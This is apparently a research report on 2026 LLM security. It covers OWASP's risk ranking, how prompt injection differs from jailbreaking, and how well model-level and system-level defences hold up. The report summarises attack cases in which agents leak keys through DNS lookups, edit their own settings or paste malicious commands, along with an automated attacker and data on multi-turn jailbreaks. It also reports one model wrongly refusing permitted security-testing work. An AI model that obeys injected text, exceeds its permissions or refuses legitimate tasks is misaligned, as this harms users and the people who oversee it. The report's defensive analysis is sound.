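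Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth. HackerDNA, which sells security training, says it fell because web developers already know how to fix the problem. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks it fell only because the entries above it became more urgent. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that unchecked output has become safe.

OWASP explicitly limits this list to models used as components inside an application. When a model can act, with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences, OWASP refers readers to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. Excessive agency falls on the boundary between the two lists, and its 2026 entry cross-references the agentic one, so a company that uses agents needs both.

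### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions rested entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote received three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leads said they did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgement.

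The vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Voters put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation rose two places although voters had put it near the bottom. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the most detailed account of the method, places misinformation "near the top" of the incident record, as does Help Net Security. Neither gives the ranking based on incidents alone, so misinformation may or may not have come first.

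OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as scores that recorded how far ahead prompt injection was in the vote, or adjusted the result by judgement. A weighted average of ranks would not have put prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best among incidents, so its score would have been at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed, would have scored 2 if it came second in both, and so would have taken first place. Readers would need the scores OWASP used to work out how much the incidents counted.

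OWASP attributes the scarcity of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successful cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people attempted the attack or if many attempts succeeded unnoticed. The second possibility deserves some weight because Microsoft's audit log, for example, flags only injections that its screening software has already detected. OWASP's explanation is also harder to accept in its simplest form because, according to HackerDNA, OWASP begins its guidance on prompt injection by admitting that no reliable way to prevent it exists. If so, limits on what a deceived model can do may have prevented some incidents, or the incidents may have occurred without reaching the databases.

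Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so they can miss a dangerous agent that a company has assembled from products that all work as designed. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes a similar gap in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but it covers products and not how a customer deploys an agent.

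An incident can also fit several labels. The EchoLeak attack could count as prompt injection because of the hostile email, improper output handling because of the image address, or sensitive information disclosure because of the data at stake. If incident reports mostly describe the harm, because that is what their writers saw, a count will favour kinds of harm, such as misinformation and disclosure, over methods of attack. OWASP may have corrected for this, but the published accounts of its method do not mention a correction.

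Misinformation also differs from the other entries because it needs no attacker. In Invicti's example, a developer's assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has no natural place for this. OWASP includes it because a wrong answer can now trigger a tool or another program without anyone reading it first. Much of the difference between the votes and the incident record may depend on whether an error that no attacker caused is counted as a security risk.

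### Possible attacks and frequent attacks

One convincing demonstration is enough to put an attack in a taxonomy. This is reasonable for a document meant to tell defenders what could happen, but an entry shows only that somebody has made the attack work, or could, under some conditions. Estimating how often the attack happens would require knowing how many people try it, how many systems are exposed and how many attempts succeed, and taxonomies do not include those figures.

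The number of entries is an equally poor measure of how often attacks occur, because it depends on how finely the compilers divide the subject. In 2026 OWASP put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection. Listing them separately would have added another risk specific to models, with no change in what attackers were doing.

Claims about coverage have the same weakness. Suppose a company's existing controls match seven of the ten techniques in a catalogue, but the other three account for half of successful attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise 70% coverage, even though the controls would address the techniques behind only half of those attacks. The controls could reduce losses by even less if the three uncovered techniques were also the most damaging.

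OWASP's ranking is based partly on incidents, which makes it more informative than an unranked taxonomy, but three quarters of the weight is still opinion about what deserves attention. Patel distinguishes the vote, which reflects what practitioners worry about, from the incidents, which show actual harm. Third place for excessive agency is a good reason to check what a company's agents can do, but it does not mean that excessive agency causes the third-largest number of incidents or the third-largest loss.

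### Sorting the ten OWASP risks

A risk is specific to learned models if it would disappear when an ordinary program with the same job and the same access replaced the model. If it would remain in much the same form, it is a conventional risk in a new setting. Some entries in the list contain substantial parts of both.

The entries in the table were grouped for this report, based on the main part of each entry. OWASP does not divide its list this way.

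| Risk | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Only with a learned model | A programmer can keep commands and data apart in an ordinary program, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Mixture | An ordinary search tool would also expose files on a badly secured drive, but only a learned model can recite its training data |
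| Excessive agency | Mixture | Ordinary programs also receive needless permissions, but they act as their code dictates, whereas a model chooses its next action as it goes |
| Supply chain | Mixture | A model file that runs hostile code when opened is a familiar kind of malware, but altered weights can cause harm without any hostile code |
| Data and model poisoning | Only with a learned model | Training data shape how a model behaves, whereas false records give an ordinary program wrong inputs and leave its rules unchanged |
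| Unbounded consumption | Conventional risk in a new place | Attackers have long overloaded services and run up their bills, though cloning a model through queries is new |
| Misinformation | Only with a learned model | Ordinary software gives wrong answers because of faulty code or data, but a language model can invent a credible one while working as designed |
| Hidden context exposure | Mixture | Developers have long left passwords where users could find them, but getting a program to reveal its instructions through conversation is new |
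| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Conventional risk in a new place | Missing access checks would also let one customer learn about another's documents through an ordinary search index |
| Improper output handling | Conventional risk in a new place | Unchecked text from a user can already attack a browser or a database, and the same checks work on text from a model |

Three entries depend on a learned model, three are conventional, and four are mixtures.

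Some placements are debatable. The ninth entry could be called a mixture because it covers embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language security post, notes that attackers can reconstruct the original text from an embedding. But an ordinary search index also contains the documents' words, so a company that protects its embeddings as carefully as the documents has dealt with most of the difference. The entry's examples also support treating it as a conventional security risk. According to HackerDNA, they include login flaws in Milvus and RAGFlow, two products used for embedding-based search, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

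Excessive agency is the most important borderline case. HackerDNA calls it privilege escalation, the familiar problem of an attacker gaining more access than they should have. That describes excessive functions and permissions well but doesn't fully describe autonomy. A payroll program with unnecessary permission to delete files won't delete them unless somebody changes the program or its instructions, whereas an agent might do so after reading a misleading email or misunderstanding its task.

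HackerDNA counts seven of the ten as recognisable web problems. The table also has seven entries with a substantial conventional part, but HackerDNA names only four of its seven, so the two counts may match partly by chance.

### Where a risk comes from and what reduces it

The origin of a risk does not determine which control will reduce it. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, Eric (2026) reviewed the measures OWASP recommends for each entry and found that for six of the ten, they were mainly least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), permission checks on the server, and checks on output before anything uses it. Those six include prompt injection, the clearest case of a risk that exists only because of the model.

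The other four risks in Eric's count need different measures. Supply-chain attacks and poisoning require control over where models and data come from, which permission checks on individual requests can't replace. He lists quotas and spending limits for unbounded consumption, and output verification for misinformation. Few of these measures involve changing the model. But Eric's count is one person's reading of OWASP's advice, and advice is weaker evidence than a test of which measures work. Some of the measures are also less familiar than they sound. A company with good access management may still have no rule that a person must approve an agent's payments.

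A diagram in OWASP's report arranges the ten risks by their part in an attack. DCOD and Eric both describe three rings:

- The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning.
- The middle ring contains conditions that make an attack worse: hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, excessive agency and improper output handling.
- The centre contains the harms: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

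Comparing the diagram with the sorting above shows that none of the ways in is purely conventional, and none of the conditions in the middle ring depends purely on a learned model. Attacks on this list therefore tend to begin with something specific to models and grow through weaknesses that programmers at least partly recognise. This supports the view that controls around the model can prevent much of the harm even when they can't prevent the first step. However, ten entries are a small sample, and the pattern depends on where each one is placed. The list also leaves out some conventional ways in, such as an unpatched server, because it focuses on risks to LLM applications. Eric adds that excessive agency can also be a way in, for instance when an attacker has already compromised one of the agent's tools.

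The project leads similarly advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list, has argued separately that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company. Wilson's position still fits the technical argument that instructions and data share one channel, and that argument doesn't depend on what Exabeam sells.

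### How many of the controls are new

A security team would recognise all but a few of the controls in the main catalogues by name. NIST's *SP 800-53* is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay, like those Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed for AI, is a selection of these controls adjusted for a particular use. A list that starts from an existing catalogue will consist mostly of existing controls.

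NIST's Cyber AI Profile starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that any organisation might aim for, such as keeping an inventory of its equipment. The preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues adds considerations about AI to those outcomes without changing them. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first bears directly on how to protect a model, so the number of entries in the profile is not the number of controls for AI systems. NIST may change the details before the final version.

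The European standards body ETSI published a baseline standard for AI security in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which has since become a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its thirteen principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Judging by their titles, most would suit any software, such as training staff, assessing threats, protecting infrastructure, vetting suppliers, testing, installing updates and monitoring. The more specific ones include documenting data, models and prompts, and making sure that people can take responsibility for what an AI system does. ETSI was free to write a standard for AI from the start, so the many familiar headings are somewhat better evidence than a NIST overlay that existing security practice applies to AI.

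OWASP has also been connecting its lists to established catalogues. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK. A separate guide in OWASP's *Resources Library* links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in existing frameworks. OWASP has also taken on the newer Agent Control Standard, which it describes as a step towards enforcing rules while agents run (OWASP, 2026). According to DCOD, the standard requires software outside the model to check every tool call. This principle, called complete mediation, is decades old in computer security, but applying it to each action of an agent takes new engineering because somebody has to define which calls are acceptable for which task.

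Few of the control headings are new, but some existing ones require new work when applied to models. The least privilege control in *SP 800-53* transfers easily to an AI assistant, because a company can use its existing tools to give the assistant's account fewer permissions. Another control in the catalogue requires systems to check that their inputs are valid. For a web form, a few lines of code can confirm that a date field contains a date. For an assistant that reads email, almost any text is a valid input, so the nearest equivalent is a classifier that screens for hostile instructions. Although it falls under an existing heading, that classifier is a model-level control with its own error rate and its own vulnerability to adaptive attackers.

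A company auditing itself may mark input validation as complete because its web forms have it, even though its AI assistant accepts a hidden paragraph in a supplier's document without any check. The company would then appear to have the control that its overlay recommends. To avoid this mistake, the audit has to record which inputs the control examines, what it can detect in them, and how it performed against someone trying to bypass it.

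## Malicious instructions in content and defences in the model

Prompt injection is arguably the risk on OWASP's list most specific to models, because a language model lacks the separation between commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection. A parameterised query sends the database a command with a blank where the user's text belongs. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so the text cannot change what the command does.

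An application can attempt something similar with a language model by labelling the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved document as coming from different sources. Ordinary software can stop a document from forging the labels, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, so the application can't force the model to act on them. It also can't keep the document from influencing the output, because a useful summary has to draw on the supplier's proposal.

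David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that they cannot fully fix it in a language model. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is worried, too, by the history of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the problem, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

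This argument rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often attacks succeed. If a model followed a hidden instruction once in a billion attempts, few companies would worry about it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI, which would gain from claiming a solution, conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. The value of a defence inside the model therefore depends on how often attacks succeed in tests and on who carries out those attacks.

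### Who attacks whom

Developers use some of the same defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, but in a jailbreak the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the intentions of the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They add that jailbreaks usually aim to produce content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files.

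A jailbreaker takes part in the conversation, sees each refusal and can try again. Cisco, which sells AI security products, measured how much this helps. Its researchers sent 15 commercial models about 30,000 single prompts, and also held more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker kept going after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%, and against Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's three Nova models went the other way and resisted long conversations better than single prompts, so a buyer can't rely on single-prompt scores even to rank models. (The coverage in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* uses the name "prompt injection",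 but role-play and rephrasing a refused request are ways for a user to attack the model's rules.)

Unlike a jailbreaker, someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually can't see how the model responds, but one page can affect every agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. A provider can close a jailbreaker's account, but the account used in an injection attack belongs to the victim.

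OpenAI's terms blur the distinction by calling a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions "direct" prompt injection, and instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages "indirect" prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests in October 2026 found its GPT-6 Sol model 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. An assistant that reads email from strangers mainly needs protection from indirect injection, where the failure rate is nearly 3%.

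### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to give instructions different weight depending on their source. In OpenAI's scheme, the system's rules outrank the application developer's instructions, which outrank the user's requests. Text returned by a tool has no authority. Developers train the model on prompts in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. Malicious instructions hidden in content still reach the trained model, but it is less likely to obey them.

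OpenAI tested this training on a small model, GPT-5 Mini. The model's score for handling conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and its score for conflicts between the system's rules and a user's instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score for conflicts between the system's rules and a developer's instructions stayed at 0.86.

Models can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of conflicts, so OpenAI also built an automated attacker, GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how it trains against defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Defenders rewarded only for resisting could do well by refusing everything. In indirect-injection scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red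 succeeded in 84% of cases against an older model, GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share.

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases. In OpenAI's own tests in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The test favoured the model, because it had trained against the same attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against Luna.

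Another test ranked the same three models in the opposite order. Gray Swan, a security testing company, developed it with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic published results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's abilities and safety. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra, 43.9% against Luna and 2.0% against Opus 5. On a single attempt, the success rate was 3.1% against Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5.

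Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, but the setup may have favoured its competitors. It ran Claude without extra safeguards and reached the other companies' models through public services that may have had some. The reversed order among OpenAI's models is harder to explain. The tests use different attacks and tasks, and either ranking may be right for some deployments, so a company that chooses a model based on one published percentage could easily choose wrongly.

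### Marking untrusted text

Text marking needs no retraining. The application surrounds a retrieved document with markers before sending it to the model, and instructs the model to treat the marked text as material to read, not as orders. A related method repeats the user's request after the document, so that the model reads the request last. Microsoft calls its version of marking "spotlighting" and combines it with a separate filter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

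Marking is attractive because it adds only a few tokens to each prompt, works with any model, and needs no separate system that could refuse a harmless request. Nasr and colleagues tested each of the two methods against the stock attacks in AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Uber also used, and measured attack success rates as low as 1% for both. When they ran an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. In a competition they organised, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against the repeated request.

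The markers probably fail because an attacker can write instructions that seem to be part of the task the user has given the model for that document. The markers show where the document begins and ends, but the model still has to judge which parts of it matter to the task.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the text. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model reads it, and an output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced an input and an output classifier to defend against jailbreaks, both trained on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

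Attackers later found requests and answers that seemed harmless when each classifier saw only its own half of the exchange. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. This was more accurate but used 50% more computing power, so the paper added a linear probe as a first stage. A language model produces long lists of intermediate numbers as it processes text. The probe multiplies these by fixed factors learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system used 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers.

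Human testers then tried to find a single method of extracting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. One attack succeeded on more than five questions, but none succeeded on all eight.

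This is a strong result, but the improvement over earlier versions is less certain than it looks. The previous generation had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four failures, and a drop from four to one could be due to chance. Expert testers outside the paid programme also used automated tools and considerable effort to find methods that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version.

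The result doesn't carry over to prompt injection. The jailbreak classifier detects dangerous subject matter, and instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them. But a sentence telling an assistant to forward the client list may be a legitimate request from the head of sales or an attack in a supplier's proposal. An injection classifier has to determine whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, which is much of the same problem the main model has.

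Anthropic's injection probes scan tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. The Opus 5 system card reports the effect of these additions separately from that of the model alone. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that write out their reasoning before they act.

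| Task | Attacker | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, tuned on earlier models, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | Automated, tuned on these scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

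In all three settings, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by roughly 90%, even without classifiers. Customers get that improvement by updating the model, so a vendor that tests its filter on an older model will overstate what the filter adds. The classifiers reduced the rate further, though unevenly. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the probes barely changed the success rate of coding attacks (0.45% without them, 0.41% with them), and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance.

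Opus 5's average attack success rate of 0.54% in computer use comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 1 in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario, and none succeeded in the others. A company whose own use resembled that scenario would therefore be much less safe than if its risk matched the average.

The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so one tuned on Opus 5 might do better. Results also depend heavily on the test. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had succeeded. Its successor, Opus 4.8, failed in more than half of the July coding scenarios. The newer model was probably no weaker, and a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the change.

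After Opus 5 recorded no successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios, The Decoder ran a headline saying it may have solved the problem. That result applies only with auto mode on, and a true success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios could also have produced it. Anthropic had not yet opened Opus 5 to its usual public bounty for successful attacks. A separate test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool also found no successful attacks across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

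### What the defences cost in refused requests

Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what the system would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those were presumably real attempts to misuse the model, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. At that 0.05% rate, a service with a million requests a day would turn away about 500.

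Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% came before the new design. The paper compares the new rate with the 0.38% of the original 2025 classifiers, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but its table gives only 0.073% for the previous generation. Two of the intermediate versions also refused slightly less than the final one.

Refusals that come from the model's training can be a bigger nuisance. In Anthropic's tests of requests related to hacking, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89%. But Sonnet 5 completed only 91.55% of the permitted tasks, such as testing a website for weaknesses, against 99.82% for Opus 5. Over 610 runs, that is about 50 failures against one, a large loss of permitted work for a gain of three percentage points in malicious requests refused. Anthropic acknowledged in Sonnet 5's system card that the model was more prone to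 excessive refusals than its predecessor.

OpenAI's results suggest that a model can become more resistant to injection without refusing more harmless requests. In the GPT-5 Mini experiment, the model's score on one test of needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00, while its score on another slipped from 0.91 to 0.90. However, a measure of how well people liked its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI also reports that training against GPT-Red did not increase needless refusals, and says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while handling unsafe ones better.

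Defences against injection cause a different kind of wrongful refusal. An employee may ask the assistant to follow the checklist in a colleague's email, and a model trained to ignore instructions in email might not do it. A detector might also block a security newsletter that quotes an attack. Anthropic's tables of injection results don't include a false-alarm rate for the probes, so a buyer can't tell from them how much legitimate work the probes would block. Nasr and colleagues found more false alarms from injection detectors than from the other defences they tested.

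### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers usually test a new defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that this is a poor measure of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

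| Type of defence | Number tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | At least 95% success against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% against one, and the other failed in every case |

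Most of the attacks were automated. A program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and modified the promising ones. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

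The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they could see its confidence score, which few real attackers could. The competition's 100% means that at least one of hundreds of participants eventually succeeded in each scenario, so it doesn't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds. Results from a search that tries many variations before recording a success or failure are more comparable to the count of scenarios in Anthropic's newer system cards (13 of 40 for Opus 5 in coding) than to the 0.56% of attempts.

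Even on the scenario count, the 2026 models do much better than the defences of 2025. The study suggests a reason. In earlier research on image classifiers, it notes, training against a fixed set of attacks had failed. Meaningful robustness came only from training in which the attacks kept improving along with the model, and it extended only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI has since trained its models in this way against GPT-Red, and their failure rate is far lower on GPT-Red's direct attacks than on indirect ones. The study is therefore still good evidence about how to test a defence, but weaker evidence about how often attacks on current models succeed.

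### Ordinary attempts and persistent experts

Most people who plant hidden instructions have not studied the defence they face and are not competing for a $20,000 prize. A company could reasonably say that a defence is worth having if it stops everyone except persistent experts. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for detectors, which they call useful but limited, because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. Stock attacks against spotlighting succeeded only 1% of the time, so a job applicant who copies a well-known trick into a CV will probably fail.

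Real attackers also have disadvantages that the tests remove. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right.

But many attackers can practise out of the victim's sight by opening an account with the same commercial assistant the victim uses. The attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent worked only after several failed designs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order. A company that built its own agent has some protection because outsiders can't easily copy its tools and instructions,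 though they may be able to buy access to the underlying model.

Expertise also spreads, because a successful injection is text that anyone can reuse until a developer trains against it. Gray Swan's test included the competition attacks because they worked on many models. Automated attackers may also make new attacks easier to devise. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but a well-funded criminal group could train something similar. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider.

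Defences in the model work best where attackers are casual and one success does little damage. A recruiter who screens thousands of CVs benefits from a defence that catches 99% of malicious instructions, because a person will interview the candidates anyway. An agent that can make large payments gives an expert a reason to spend weeks on a single message, and the success rate of ordinary attempts is a poor guide to whether that message will work. Better training and classifiers make the attack harder. If the company can't tolerate even one success, it also needs limits that hold when the model has been fooled, such as those in CaMeL, a design that restricts the model's actions from outside.

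## Limits enforced outside the model

Engineers design operating systems on the assumption that any program may be malicious. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system first checks its permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several US universities, argues that designers should treat agents the same way. They should assume that the model might request any action, and enforce rules at the points where its outputs become actions. A rule that stops a hijacked assistant from emailing the client list will also stop an assistant that has misunderstood its task from doing so. The paper develops an earlier report, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* by Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025).

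A reference monitor is software that checks each action an agent requests against a written policy and allows only the actions that the policy permits. A user, administrator or developer writes the policy, and nothing the agent reads can add to the agent's permissions. The protection depends on the reference monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them working correctly. Together these are called the trusted computing base, which does not include the model. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a second language model would make a poor reference monitor because it might refuse 99% of forbidden requests and leave attackers to search for the other 1%.

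The position paper takes five principles from older computer security:

- **Least privilege.** An assistant that summarises suppliers' proposals has no need to open the client list, so it should not be able to.
- **A protected trusted base.** The agent must not be able to alter the policy or the software that enforces it.
- **Complete mediation.** The reference monitor has to check every request, with no way round it.
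- **Secure information flow.** The system controls where data go after the agent has read them. An assistant might be entitled to read the client list and to fetch web pages, but not to put client names into a web address.
- **Allowance for human error.** Users will approve requests they don't understand, and administrators will make policies too generous, so the design has to tolerate both.

### Eleven attacks on agents

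The position paper applies these principles to eleven published attacks. It marks all eleven as breaking secure information flow, so for each attack the table lists only the other principles the paper marks as broken.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made the assistant find private data and hide them in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
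| Devin (exposed ports) | A web page made this coding agent publish its whole file system on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | Hostile text made the agent send passwords and keys to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A ticket in a project tracker made the code editor leak credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file made the agent send keys out inside DNS lookups, which turn domain names into network addresses | Least privilege |
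| AI ClickFix | A web page made an agent paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT memory | A document planted instructions in the app's saved memories, which then leaked the user's later conversations | Protected trusted base |
| Amp | A coding agent edited its own settings file so that it could run the attacker's commands | Protected trusted base |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file made the assistant run a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
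| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page made a browsing agent copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human error |

The paper's table marks six attacks as breaking least privilege, but the count is approximate because the paper's description of the ChatGPT memory attack also mentions least privilege. The Claude Code attack looks like a failure of complete mediation too. The tool required approval for many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, so an attacker who controls that domain can read whatever the agent has written into the name.

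The researchers chose the cases themselves. One of them, Johann Rehberger, specialises in getting agents to leak data or run commands, and he had originally published ten of the eleven. A collection built this way would nearly always show a failure of information flow, so finding one in all eleven cases is weak evidence about attacks in general. The researchers also concede that, for most of the cases, a complete defence depends on solving open research problems. The analysis is good evidence that each product lacked a check, but weaker evidence that anyone could have added one without making the product much less useful.

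### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such checks into an agent. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

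1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
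4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. Because the address came from the email, it gets the same untrusted label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the rule for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, it blocks the message or asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model might try to follow it, but it can only return an address, and the program has no line that forwards anything. The supplier's hidden paragraph about the client list would also fail, because a plan to summarise a proposal contains no step that opens the list.

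A subtler attacker could write that Bob has a new address, so that the program runs as planned but addresses the reminder to the attacker. Willison's 2023 design, which CaMeL extends, separated the two models but had no labels, so it would have allowed this. In CaMeL, the false address keeps its untrusted label, and the rule for outgoing mail catches it.

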